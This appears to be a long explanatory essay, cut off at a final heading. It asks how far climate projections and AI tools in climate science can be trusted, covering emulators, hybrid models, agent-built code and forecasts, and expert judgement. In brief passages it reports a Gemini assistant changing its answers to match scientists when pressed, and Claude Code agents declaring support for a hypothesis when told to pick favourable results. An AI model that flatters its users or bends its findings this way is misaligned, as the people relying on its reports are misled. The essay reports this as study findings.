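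A projection can fail because the model is wrong or because emissions did not follow the scenario. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues calculated how much each model warmed for a given change in forcing:

*R* = 3.7 × Δ*T* / Δ*F*

Here Δ*T* is the warming, Δ*F* is the change in human-caused forcing, and 3.7 is the assumed forcing for doubled carbon dioxide. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

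The best-known case is a 1988 projection by a NASA team under James Hansen. Scenario B, which the team considered perhaps the most plausible of its three, projected about 54 per cent more warming than occurred. Forcing in the scenario also rose 27 per cent faster than the best estimate of actual forcing. Correcting for this by dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves an excess of about 21 per cent, which is within the uncertainty of the comparison. Most of the overestimate came from methane and from industrial gases called halocarbons, whose levels rose more slowly than the team had assumed.

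The correction does not work for every projection. Hansen's Scenario C failed the corrected test, although the same model passed it with Scenarios A and B. The formula assumes that warming and forcing rise together, but in Scenario C forcing stops rising after 2000 while the planet keeps warming, because the oceans are still responding to the earlier increase.

Hausfather and colleagues also scored each projection on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than predicting no warming. The average was 0.69 with or without the correction for forcing. The early projections were demanding tests, because modellers in 1970 could not have tuned their models to warming that had not happened, and scientists at the time thought the world had been cooling for several decades.

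But the 17 projections amount to far fewer than 17 independent tests. Three came from Hansen's 1988 model, and the researchers compared all 17 with overlapping years of the same warming. Wide uncertainties also make it easier for a projection to count as consistent. Some models from the 1970s succeeded partly because their errors cancelled out. They ignored the time it takes to heat the ocean, which made the projected warming too fast, and greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide, which reduced it.

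For its 2021 report, the IPCC redrew the comparison for some of the projections, using a newer temperature record that runs to 2020. Its chart, *Assessing past projections of global temperature change*, compares warming with forcing only up to 2017.

RealClimate (2019) concluded from the study that today's models are probably right "for mostly the right reasons", while noting that climate sensitivity remains uncertain. That conclusion seems fair for global temperature, the only result Hausfather and colleagues tested. They chose it partly because it was the result most often available from early models. A model could predict global temperature correctly and still put the rain in the wrong place, or predict a city's annual rainfall correctly but not its heaviest hour of rain. The researchers expect other changes to become testable as they grow large enough to stand out from natural variation.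 This could take much longer for the rare storms that overwhelm drains than it did for global temperature.

### Schneider's argument for an auditable chain

If nobody can check a rainfall projection in time, people need another reason to trust it. The case that Schneider makes for relying on an auditable chain of reasoning has four premises:

1. People must act on some predictions before anyone can check them. This is true of aircraft as well as storm drains, because a company has to build an aircraft before it can test it in flight.
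2. Frequent checks can justify trust in a system that nobody understands. This applies to AI weather forecasts and to the AI system AlphaFold, whose predicted protein structures people can compare with laboratory measurements.
3. A projection for several decades ahead cannot build up such a record before people have to use it.
4. A prediction can also earn trust by following from its assumptions through a series of links, if people can test each link separately and know the conditions in which it works.

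Schneider concludes that trust in climate projections has to rest on such a chain, and that this limits how people can use AI to make them.

The premises are plausible, but the conclusion needs another, that only frequent checks or an auditable chain can justify trust. His aircraft example suggests that trust usually depends on both. Engineers trust their calculations for a new wing partly because they have compared similar calculations with the performance of many earlier aircraft, but climate scientists have no earlier planets to compare theirs with.

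Conventional climate models also fall somewhat short of the ideal. Forster and colleagues say that it is generally difficult to find out what information went into a model's parameterizations, and that modellers may have adjusted the model during its development to match past warming. Reading the code may not tell an outsider why they chose a particular number.

A more serious objection is that a projection can be unreliable even when each of its steps is probably good enough. If each of the eight steps independently had a 95 per cent chance of being good enough, all eight would be good enough only 66 per cent of the time. The steps can also interact. Climate Etc.'s *Escape from model land* (2019) quotes a paper on the hawkmoth effect, in which a tiny error in a model's equations can eventually ruin even a forecast that gives only probabilities. In the more familiar butterfly effect, the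 tiny error that can ruin a weather forecast is in the starting conditions. The paper presents the hawkmoth effect as a possibility for climate models. The record since 1970 suggests that projections of global temperature are not so fragile, but there is no similar record for local rainfall.

The hot models are a clearer example, because simulating clouds more realistically made some of them worse at reproducing past warming. Modellers had tested the simulated clouds against observations, and the clouds had passed. The problem appeared only when they compared the whole model with the temperature record and with ancient climates. Researchers could then trace the high sensitivity to particular clouds because they could examine the model's parts separately.

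That suggests a different objection, that an opaque model could earn trust by passing enough varied tests of its own. Ancient climates cover a much wider range than the five thirty-year periods since 1850. Modellers simulate the last ice age with 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide, a warm period about three million years ago with 400, and the early Eocene, about 50 million years ago, with more than 1,000. Suppose an AI system had learned nothing about these climates in training and still simulated them all correctly, along with the cooling after Pinatubo and the warming since the 1970s. An engineer would have good reason to prefer it to an auditable model that had failed the same tests.

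The difficulty is the number of tests. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the highest failure rate that remains plausible, at the usual 95 per cent level, is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For five tests this is 45 per cent, and for 300 it is 1 per cent. A weather forecasting system can pass hundreds of tests within a few years, but geologists cannot supply hundreds of ancient climates. The evidence they do have is also uncertain: estimates of carbon dioxide in the early Eocene vary so much that some modellers use 1,120 parts per million and others 1,680. Tests against ancient climates also would not show whether the system could predict the heaviest hour of rain in a city.

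Physical knowledge partly makes up for the shortage of tests. A model built on the conservation of energy cannot create heat from nothing, even in conditions where it has not been tested, whereas a system that has only learned patterns might. Each well-tested part of the model rules out some possible errors, so the complete model needs fewer tests to justify the same trust. A model that uses AI only for the cloud formula could keep much of this advantage, provided that researchers can test the formula separately and then retest the whole model with it in place.

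## What AI does in climate prediction now

Climate scientists use two kinds of AI. Some models learn from climate data and calculate temperatures, winds and rain. Language-model agents read papers, write code and run experiments, as a scientist does. Success or failure with one kind is weak evidence about the other, because a model can forecast a storm without being able to explain it, or the reverse.

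### How a weather emulator works

An emulator is a machine-learning model that imitates either a physics-based model or a record of past weather. Many emulators learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines measurements with a physics-based forecasting model. Yermakov, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE*, describe a typical one called M-ACE2S. It divides the globe into a grid of 180 by 360 cells, divides time into six-hour steps, and calculates

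*x*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₜ, *b*ₜ)

Here *x*ₜ is the state of the atmosphere at step *t*, *b*ₜ is the set of outside conditions, such as sunlight and sea surface temperature, and *f* is a neural network with about 800 million adjustable numbers. Training compares each calculated state with the one in ERA5 and adjusts *f* to reduce the difference. The 30 years of training data contain almost 44,000 steps, and ERA5 already contains the right answer for each one.

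The emulator starts from today's atmosphere, calculates its state six hours later, and uses the result as its new starting point, so a two-week forecast takes 56 steps. Doug McNeall of the UK Met Office says in *Experts* (Tandon, 2026) that such systems are accurate and need far less computing power than conventional models. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts now issues AI forecasts alongside its conventional ones.

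Emulators can rival physics-based forecasts partly because they do not need a separate formula for clouds. They learn the combined effect of small clouds on large-scale weather from past weather data, and they are trained directly for forecast accuracy. They also benefit from the length of the weather record and from daily checks on forecasts.

Climate researchers use the same kind of emulator to simulate decades, giving it observed sea surface temperatures. A 46-year run takes about 67,000 steps. Land warmed by 0.96°C between 1981 and 2014, or about 0.00002°C per step, while the temperature in one place can change by several degrees between morning and afternoon. An emulator could therefore miss the warming entirely and still get almost the same training score.

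### The AIMIP comparison

The AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP) is the largest comparison of climate emulators so far. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) reports results for eight models from six groups. The groups were to train their models on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2014, then run each five times from late 1978 to the end of 2024, so that the last ten years would test the models outside the training period. They also ran the models with the whole sea surface 2°C or 4°C warmer.

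The models received observed sea temperatures and sea ice, but the organisers did not allow carbon dioxide as an input because it rises so steadily that an emulator can use it to identify the date. The emulator can then learn when particular events happened, such as major El Niños, the periodic warmings of the tropical Pacific.

Most of the emulators did well under historical conditions. They usually matched the average climate in ERA5 more closely than GFDL-CM4, a conventional physics-based model, did, and they reproduced the effects of El Niño on temperature and rain. The comparison favours the emulators, because they were trained on ERA5 and GFDL-CM4 was not tuned directly to match it. The emulators tended to understate day-to-day variation, typically by 2 to 10 per cent, though not for rain.

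The models differed much more in how they handled warming. The table leaves out the low-resolution version of NeuralGCM.

| Model | Warming, 1979–2014 | Warming, 2015–2024 | Sea surface 4°C warmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-HRD | Mostly captured | Mostly captured | Close to the physics-based model |
| DLESyM | Mostly captured | Mostly captured | Close to the physics-based model |
| ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen | Mostly captured | Mostly captured | Warms, but not more over land |
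| cBottle-1.3 | Mostly captured | Too little | Land cools |
| ACE2.1-ERA5 | Too little | Too little | Land cools |
| MD-1.5 | Too little | Too little | Land cools |

Henn and colleagues judged the warmed-ocean runs against GFDL-CM4 and physical theory. Both indicate that land should warm more than the sea, but three models cooled the land. All three had also shown too little warming in 2015–2024, so the ten-year test gave some indication of this failure. How well the models matched warming in the training years was less informative, since cBottle-1.3 had captured most of it.

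DLESyM's success may be partly due to how it handles missing data. Sea temperatures do not exist on land, so its developers fill the gaps by interpolating between coasts, and in the warmed-ocean runs they raised the filled values too. DLESyM therefore received warmer values over land, while cBottle-1.3, MD-1.5 and the two ArchesWeather models did not. Henn and colleagues doubt that the treatment of land explains all the differences, because ACE2.1-ERA5 and NeuralGCM treat it in broadly similar ways but responded very differently.

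*Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (Baxter, Rucker and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs that the models had got right answers for the wrong reasons. Over 34 years, the models' land temperature trends ranged from 0.28°C of cooling to 1.18°C of warming, compared with 0.63 to 1.06°C of warming in physics-based models. Most of the AIMIP models also simulated cooling in the stratosphere, the layer above the weather. The real stratosphere has cooled, but mainly because of carbon dioxide and ozone, and the models had no information about either.

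The winds high above the equator reverse direction in a cycle of roughly two years. From 1980 to 2014, cBottle-1.3 followed this cycle almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.98 with ERA5, but from 2015 to 2024 the correlation was −0.1. The model had apparently reproduced the timing of the cycle in its training data without learning what drives it.

Emulators may also make predictions look more certain than they are. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models disagreed about monthly land temperature. The variance between five AIMIP models was 0.73, compared with 2.18 between five physics-based models. The AIMIP models agree partly because they learned the same seasons from the same record. When the sea surface was 2°C warmer, the variance between them nearly doubled to 1.42, although so few models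 can give only a rough estimate.

The AIMIP models also produced milder extremes than the physics-based models, whose threshold for the hottest 1 per cent of months was more than 1°C higher. Compared with ERA5, the AIMIP models varied too little and the physics-based models too much. The physics-based models also had larger average errors, so neither group is reliable for extremes on its own. A model that understates extremes would be a particular concern for an engineer sizing a storm drain.

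### Learned correlations and two remedies

In *AI and climate modeling update*, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2026) describes emulators' responses to a warmer ocean as very diverse and mostly unreliable. He suggests that emulators learn correlations and predict as if these will persist. For example, the weather six hours from now is usually much like the weather now, so an emulator learns to rely heavily on the current state. If researchers suddenly warm the simulated ocean, the emulator may keep the air much as it was, whereas a physics-based model would warm the air too.

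Persistence could explain why an emulator simulates too little warming, but not why three emulators simulated cooling over land, so other correlations must also be involved. Baxter and colleagues tested one, between ocean temperature and carbon dioxide, in ACE2-ERA5, an earlier emulator that does receive carbon dioxide as an input. When they held carbon dioxide constant and let the ocean warm as observed, the emulator's land warming disappeared. Physics-based models in a similar experiment kept about two-thirds of their land warming, because warm, moist air from the ocean heats the land. Ocean temperature and carbon dioxide had risen together throughout the emulator's training data, so it had no good way to learn their separate effects.

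Schmidt describes a proposed remedy of training emulators on simulations with varied, almost random changes in conditions, which need not be realistic. If ocean temperature often jumps without warning, an emulator that assumes conditions will persist will make large errors, and training will push it towards responding to the ocean.

In *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) ran a physics-based model, SHiELD, nine times for five years each. The sea surface warmed by 1°C a year, while every 30 days carbon dioxide jumped to a random level between a quarter of a central value and four times that value. They then trained an emulator on these runs and more conventional ones. It accurately reproduced SHiELD's response to an ocean 4°C warmer and to a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide. Earlier versions had failed both tests despite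 training on more data. In the quadrupling test, one had jumped almost immediately to the climate that should develop only after the ocean has warmed.

This is an improvement, and it also makes the emulator easy to check, because researchers can run SHiELD on a new case and compare the results. Schmidt cites such checks as one reason emulation has succeeded in tuning models, filling in scenarios between those already simulated, and producing large sets of runs. Clark and colleagues' emulator can simulate about 775 years a day on a single processor.

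But an emulator trained this way also learns SHiELD's mistakes. If SHiELD's clouds respond wrongly to warming, the emulator's will too, and comparing the two would not reveal the error. Such an emulator lets researchers explore what a physics-based model implies with less computing, but it does not help them determine which physics-based model is right about clouds.

Yermakov and colleagues looked for a remedy that needs only the historical record. At each training step they hid up to 20 of the emulator's 44 inputs at random, so that it could not depend too heavily on any one of them. The emulator underestimated the warming trend for 2015 onwards by 0.18°C per decade with this method, compared with 0.28°C without it. The method still cannot supply examples of a climate that the record does not contain.

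Schmidt also writes that none of these emulators is a real climate model yet, because they have no climate sensitivity to carbon dioxide and cannot simulate the last ice age. Clark and colleagues' emulator is partly an exception because it responds to carbon dioxide when connected to a simplified ocean, but it was trained to reproduce SHiELD's response. Researchers have cautiously begun testing emulators on ancient climates. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) tested ocean emulators on a simulation of the mid-Holocene, about 6,000 years ago. The researchers chose this period because its average climate differed only modestly from the one in the training data, whereas future warming could shift ocean temperature and salinity much further.

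### Hybrid models

A hybrid model keeps the physical equations for large-scale motion and replaces parameterizations, such as the formula for clouds, with machine learning. Google's NeuralGCM is the best-known example. In AIMIP it was the only model to respond plausibly to a 4°C warmer ocean without raised land temperatures as an input. Baxter and colleagues also found that all of NeuralGCM's runs closely followed the observed warming over land. They attribute this to the part of the model that solves the equations of motion, which carries heat from the ocean to the land.

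One successful model does not show that hybrids are generally better, and there are few others to compare it with. Schmidt gives two reasons why hybrids have developed more slowly than he expected. First, most climate models are written in Fortran, a programming language from the 1950s, while machine-learning tools mostly use Python, and connecting the two is harder than it sounds. Second, learned components make the whole simulation break down or produce nonsense more often than conventional parameterizations do.

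A third difficulty is training. Developers can train a cloud component separately to match examples, but small errors may grow once it interacts with the rest of the model. Training it inside the full model avoids this, but requires knowing how each of its adjustable numbers affects the final result. Machine-learning software calculates these effects, called gradients, automatically. Most Fortran climate models have no practical way to calculate them, which is one reason to translate the models.

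### Agents that do a modeller's work

Some research centres have spent years and millions of dollars translating their climate models into languages that suit modern processors. In *FESOM2-JAX v1.0*, Koldunov, Danilov and colleagues (2026) used language-model agents to translate FESOM2, a model of the world's oceans and sea ice, into JAX, a Python system that calculates gradients. The new version can simulate about 113 years a day at low resolution on one machine with four processors.

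The team checked the translation at several levels:

1. They divided the model into small pieces, each containing roughly one subroutine's worth of physics, and compared every piece with an earlier translation that recorded all its intermediate results. Simple calculations had to agree to about 15 decimal places and long sums to about 12.
2. They ran about 640 automatic tests, including tests of whether the pieces passed information correctly from one time step to the next.
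3. They simulated 1958 to 2019 with both the new version and the Fortran original. Average sea-surface temperatures typically differed by 0.004°C.

The long simulation was necessary because an earlier version of the translation had a fault that slowly leaked fresh water, which showed up only as a drift in salinity over decades. Every piece had passed its own test, so the team concluded that the fault lay where two pieces joined. They found it by checking which physical quantities the model failed to conserve.

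These checks show that the translation is faithful to the original ocean model, not that the model is accurate. Both versions differ from observed sea-surface temperatures by 0.61°C, about 150 times the difference between them, and both put the Gulf Stream's warm water in the wrong place.

According to Columbia Climate School's *Event Recap* (2026), the computational scientist Stephan Hoyer told a meeting at Columbia University in September that Claude had added a feature to an atmospheric model in a couple of hours, with very little supervision. He had estimated that the work would take a doctoral student three months. Pierre Gentine, a professor at Columbia, worried at the same meeting that junior scientists who rely on AI agents will not get the hands-on experience they need to develop intuition.

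AI agents have also built a forecasting system. California's reservoir managers rely on a state forecast called Bulletin 120, which predicts how much water melting snow will add to rivers from April to July. Lopez-Gomez, Brenner and Schneider (2026), in *Probabilistic seasonal streamflow forecasting across California's snow-fed basins through agentic discovery*, describe an alternative called Flowracle. (The third author is Tapio Schneider, who argues for auditable chains of reasoning.) One AI assistant searched for data, read earlier research and wrote a first version. A second system then searched among thousands of possible designs by repeatedly changing the code and keeping changes that reduced the forecast error. Lopez-Gomez said at Columbia that development took one to two months.

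People chose the task, the physical constraints and the measure of error, and steered the agents much as a senior researcher supervises a junior one. The measure penalises a forecast *f* of the level that flow should stay below with probability *q*. If the actual flow is *y*, the penalty is

*q*(*y* − *f*) when *y* is above *f*, and (1 − *q*)(*f* − *y*) when it is below.

For a level that flow should be below in only one year in ten, *q* is 0.1, so overestimating is penalised nine times as heavily as underestimating by the same amount. As with the Brier score, a forecaster does best on average by stating the true level.

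The agents made some useful technical choices of their own, including a correction that removed most of a bias in Flowracle's predictions. Flowracle predicts the logarithm of the flow. An error of 0.3 in the logarithm multiplies the flow by 1.35 if it is too high and by 0.74 if it is too low, so equal errors in both directions give an average flow about 5 per cent too high.

Lopez-Gomez and colleagues tested Flowracle on 23 river basins from 2021 to 2025, years which they had not used to develop it. Its errors were lower than Bulletin 120's by 36 per cent for forecasts issued in February, 18 per cent in March and 27 per cent in April. Flowracle did worse in the Kern River basin in the south, where it had less snow data. Its forecast ranges were better calibrated than Bulletin 120's but still imperfect. Flow should fall below the one-in-ten level 10 per cent of the time, but it did so 16 per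 cent of the time for Flowracle and 22 per cent for Bulletin 120.

The test covers 115 combinations of basin and year, but a dry winter affects many basins at once. If results for different basins in the same year had a correlation of 0.5, the 115 would provide only as much evidence as about ten independent results. But the test was harder than five average years would have been, because it included a drought with less runoff than any year in the training record and the largest April snowpack in over seven decades.

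Koldunov's team could check the agents' work against the original ocean model, and Lopez-Gomez's team could check it against river measurements. Lopez-Gomez expects agents to increase trust because they can also write tests that scientists used to skip as too much work. These tests should help climate modellers find coding errors and violations of physical laws, but testing a cloud formula for a warmer climate would still be difficult.

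### Direct tests of judgement

Few studies have tested whether language models can weigh climate evidence themselves. An early one, *ClimateX* (2023), tested whether models could identify the confidence ratings that IPCC authors had given to sentences in the sixth assessment. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) used the same data and found that too much reasoning made models' confidence less well calibrated. But a model could guess many of the ratings from the sentences' wording, or remember them from the published report, without weighing any evidence.

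Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, used language models in place of a panel of experts. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates with reasons, read an anonymous summary of the group's views, and revise their answers, which typically takes three to four months. Lorenz and Fritz gave five copies of a language model different expert roles and repeated a 2019 survey about how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. Across this survey and two about cybersecurity, the models' estimates agreed with those of the human panels on most quantities. The estimates differed most where every panel was least certain, including those for the distant future.

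The models' training data could have included the 2019 survey. Lorenz and Fritz consider memorization implausible because the estimates extend to 2300, but a model could memorize the experts' published estimates for 2300 even though the actual sea level is unknown. They also tested accuracy on cybersecurity questions with known answers, but for sea level they could measure only agreement with experts, who may be wrong. A clear advantage over a human panel is that researchers can repeat the method cheaply whenever new evidence appears. When Lorenz and Fritz added research published after the survey, the models updated their estimates.

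Reviewing scientific literature also takes judgement. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), two researchers rated three AI-written syntheses against a manual review of 102 articles. One had led that review, and the other studies severe storms. The researchers gave the AI tools ten themes to cover, four of which came from concerns the human reviewers had already raised, so the tools did not have to discover those problems themselves.

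In the most realistic test so far, *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026), 13 climate scientists wrote a report with an assistant based on Google's Gemini. They assessed whether the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of currents that carries heat through the Atlantic, is stable. Observations, indirect records of the past and climate models give conflicting evidence. The assistant wrote the first outline and drafts, and the scientists revised them through 104 versions over five weeks in late 2025.

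The work took about 46 hours, and the participants estimated that a comparable report would normally take 100 to 200. They kept most of what the assistant wrote, but contributed 58 per cent of the final content themselves. The section on whether the currents have already slowed needed the most work, almost 15 hours, and grew from 675 words and 7 references to 2,376 words and 31 references. The assistant had trouble combining numerical results, identified too few caveats, and sometimes changed its answer to match a scientist's view when pressed.

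Newer models might need less correction. The study also had no comparison group, and the scientists who judged the assistant's usefulness were among the paper's authors. A second group working without the assistant could have shown how much time it saved and whether it changed the report's conclusions, but it could not have shown which group was right about the currents.

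## How reliable human judgement is without feedback

The scientists who corrected Gemini's draft about the Atlantic currents had no known answers to check against either. People learn from feedback too, so a lack of it may weaken their judgement as much as it weakens reinforcement learning. Whether AI could replace human judgement about the climate of 2060 depends partly on how good that judgement is.

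### When expert intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting mistakes in intuitive judgement. Gary Klein, also a psychologist, studied fire commanders who made good decisions quickly without comparing options. To their surprise, Kahneman and Klein agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition:

1. The environment is regular enough to provide valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with what happens next.
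2. The expert has had enough opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with rapid and clear feedback.

Nurses who care for sick newborns can meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they could not explain how. Stock traders fail the first condition, because the price of a stock already reflects any public information that would help predict it. Feedback can also mislead. One early twentieth-century doctor's predictions of typhoid often came true because he was infecting the patients himself. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and he did not wash his hands between patients.

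Experts may be skilled in only part of their work. Kahneman and Klein give the example of weather forecasters, who predict temperature and rain better than hail. Experts often cannot tell where their skill ends, because confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

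Climate prediction meets the first condition better than the second. Physics makes the climate fairly regular, but nobody has made dozens of 35-year projections and seen how they turned out. However, the conditions apply to intuition, meaning answers that come to mind without deliberate reasoning, whereas a projection relies mostly on calculations that other scientists can examine. The conditions are more relevant to the choices around those calculations, such as a modeller's intuition that a cloud formula will still work in a warmer world.

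### Experts against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared how well experts, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as academic success and violence. The formulas used only some of the information the experts had, yet they were more accurate in almost every study. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine. Formulas did better in 63, experts in 8, and there was no real difference in the other 65.

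According to Kahneman and Klein, most of the tasks in these studies had only weak cues, which people struggle to detect and use consistently, so the studies do not show experts missing obvious signs. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg demonstrated the effect of inconsistency in 1970. He asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements. On new patients, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on.

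A formula can beat the person it imitates because it leaves out random variation. Suppose the consistent part of a clinician's judgements has a correlation of *r* with the truth and accounts for a share *c* of their variance. If the rest is noise, the judgements themselves have a correlation of only

*r*√*c*

If *r* is 0.4 and *c* is 0.5, the clinician's judgements have a correlation of 0.28 with the truth, while a formula that perfectly captured the consistent part of those judgements would reach 0.4.

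Most formulas need known outcomes. Kahneman and Klein list several requirements, including a reliable measure of success, a body of similar cases and little risk that changing conditions will make the formula obsolete. Formulas have outperformed psychologists, but this does not show that a formula would outperform climate scientists, because a projection for 2060 meets none of these three requirements well. Goldberg's method needs only the experts' judgements, not known outcomes. It could make climate scientists' assessments more consistent, but it would also preserve any mistake they make consistently.

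### Tetlock's political forecasters

Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of expert predictions on questions whose answers take a long time to arrive. Gardner and Tetlock (2011) report in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* that about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made some 28,000 predictions, such as whether inflation would rise, fall or stay the same. The project ran for almost 20 years, according to Collins's review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*.

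The average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing, and slightly less accurate than always predicting more of the same. Formal statistical models did best. Experts who drew on many sources and readily expressed doubt did somewhat better than guessing, while those who confidently applied one big idea to everything did worse. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton (*Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*) that the main finding was that political experts are seriously overconfident.

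Kahneman and Klein blame poor forecasts more on the environment than on the experts, and call long-term political forecasting "simply impossible". That seems too strong, since specialists in Tetlock's later study were good at ranking countries by how likely they were to have nuclear weapons in 25 years. The experts in his original study also worked alone, which Gardner and Tetlock consider far from ideal. Gardner and Tetlock contrast those experts with weather forecasters, who are among the best-calibrated professionals because they make explicit predictions and soon find out whether they were right.

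Climate projection lies somewhere between the two. Feedback is as slow as in long-range political forecasting, but the atmosphere follows known physical laws and does not react to forecasts. Climate scientists also use formal models, the kind of method that did best in Tetlock's study. His results therefore apply more to a climate scientist's unaided opinion than to a projection.

### When many teams analyse the same data

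Experts can also disagree after the data have been collected. Researchers have given the same data to many teams to measure how much the choice of method matters.

Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, gave 70 teams brain scans of 108 people who had made risky decisions. Each team had up to 100 days to say whether the scans supported nine hypotheses about activity in particular parts of the brain. No two teams analysed the scans in the same way. On average, 20 per cent of teams disagreed with the majority, and the maximum possible was 50 per cent.

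The teams' detailed brain maps agreed more closely than their yes-or-no answers. When the researchers pooled the maps, they found support for four of the hypotheses, although most teams had answered no to three of them. Many teams had apparently found weak evidence and judged it insufficient. A vote discards such evidence, so people who want to combine experts' views should ask for estimates and reasons as well as yes-or-no answers.

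Disagreement was greater in a study of social policy. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, asked 161 researchers in 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams produced 1,253 estimates from the same international survey. About a quarter were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, 17 per cent were significantly positive, and the rest did not differ significantly from zero. Some teams gave separate answers for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions:

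| Conclusion | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The hypothesis should be rejected | 54 | 60.7% |
| The evidence supports the hypothesis | 23 | 25.8% |
| These data cannot test it | 12 | 13.5% |

Breznau and colleagues then tried to explain the spread. They recorded 107 choices that at least three teams had made, such as which countries to include, and measured the researchers' expertise and prior beliefs. These factors left 95.2 per cent of the variation in the estimates unexplained. Teams with more expertise did not agree with each other more closely. Some of the remaining variation may come from another 59 choices that only one or two teams had made, which the analysis left out, and from many small choices combining in complicated ways.

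Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the teams were testing several hypotheses rather than one. They could choose how to measure immigration and which of six kinds of policy to study, from pensions to housing, and immigration might affect support for some but not others. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science, where researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. Both points can be right. The vague question caused some of the disagreement, but experts often have to answer vague questions.

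Even the role of the researchers' politics is in dispute. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) used data from the same experiment to argue that researchers' views on immigration influenced their results. *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* (Auspurg and Brüderl) traced that finding to a coding error that effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams.

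A single expert's answer can therefore leave out a lot of uncertainty. If one hydrologist estimates a city's future rainfall, the stated range may account for the limits of the data but not for the different estimate another competent hydrologist might have reached from the same data.

### AI agents given the same task

Researchers have recently repeated these experiments with AI agents. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude agents test six hypotheses about trading in a stock-market fund. They based the design on a human study that took 343 researchers the equivalent of 27 years of work. The agents took about 25 hours and cost $1,558.

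The agents also disagreed with one another. Those that measured trading volume in dollars typically found it rising by 6.1 per cent a year, while those that counted shares found it falling by 4.6 per cent. But the agents used a narrower range of methods than the human teams. All 150 fitted a trend line, and none used the relative-change method that 58 per cent of the human teams chose. Gao and Xiao note that the wording of the instructions may have encouraged this.

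Not all studies find less variety. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, repeated the immigration task with 20 runs each of Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The researchers judged that, overall, Codex's methods were as varied as the human teams' and Claude Code's were more varied. Claude Code produced about 53 estimates per run, compared with 16 per human team. The agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones. But the Codex analyses resembled each other more than the human analyses did, and both agents chose from a narrower range of countries than the human teams did.

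In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), AI agents and people used the same data to judge whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The answer was yes in 86 per cent of the agents' analyses and 76 per cent of the human ones. The agents' conclusions clustered around a moderate yes and a weak no, while the human conclusions were more evenly spread. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, however, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) found that human experts varied less than a leading language model on a different data-analysis task and were more accurate on average.

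Agents may also agree with each other for poor reasons. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, written reviews by other AI agents barely changed the spread. The researchers then showed the agents the five top-rated reports, and many copied a method from them. 87 per cent of the agents that had measured volume in dollars switched to shares, and 68 per cent of those that had used shares switched to dollars. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) found that AI reanalyses of published studies were closer to the original results than to those of human reanalyses. This could mean either that the AI reanalyses were accurate or that the models were biased towards the published answer.

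Less spread is therefore not a merit in itself. If every member of a panel shares an error *b* and also has an independent error of typical size *σ*, the average of *n* members' estimates has a typical error of

√(*b*² + *σ*²/*n*)

Suppose that scientists and AI agents each estimate how much rain falls in a city's heaviest hour. The scientists have a shared error of 1 millimetre and individual errors of 10 millimetres, while the AI agents have a shared error of 3 millimetres and individual errors of 3 millimetres.

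| Source of the estimate | Scientists | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| One member | 10.0 mm | 4.2 mm |
| Average of 70 members | 1.6 mm | 3.0 mm |

With these made-up numbers, a city should ask an agent if it can ask only one source, but the scientists if it can ask 70. The many-analyst studies can measure the spread but not the shared error, because nobody knows the right answer.

AI agents are also easy to steer. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had agents run 4,946 analyses of three datasets, a third of which another AI system rejected as invalid. Changing the instructions from sceptical to strongly seeking confirmation raised the share of analyses supporting the hypothesis by 34 to 66 percentage points. The instructions made a difference even among the analyses that passed the check.

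When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, the number of runs that declared support for it rose from 2 of 20 to 18 of 20, though the estimates barely changed. Many of those runs had not stated in advance what would count as support. With Codex, the number rose only from 3 to 5. Agreeing on a decision rule before seeing the results would make it harder to steer either people or AI towards a conclusion in this way.

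### Testing the judges when the answer is out of reach

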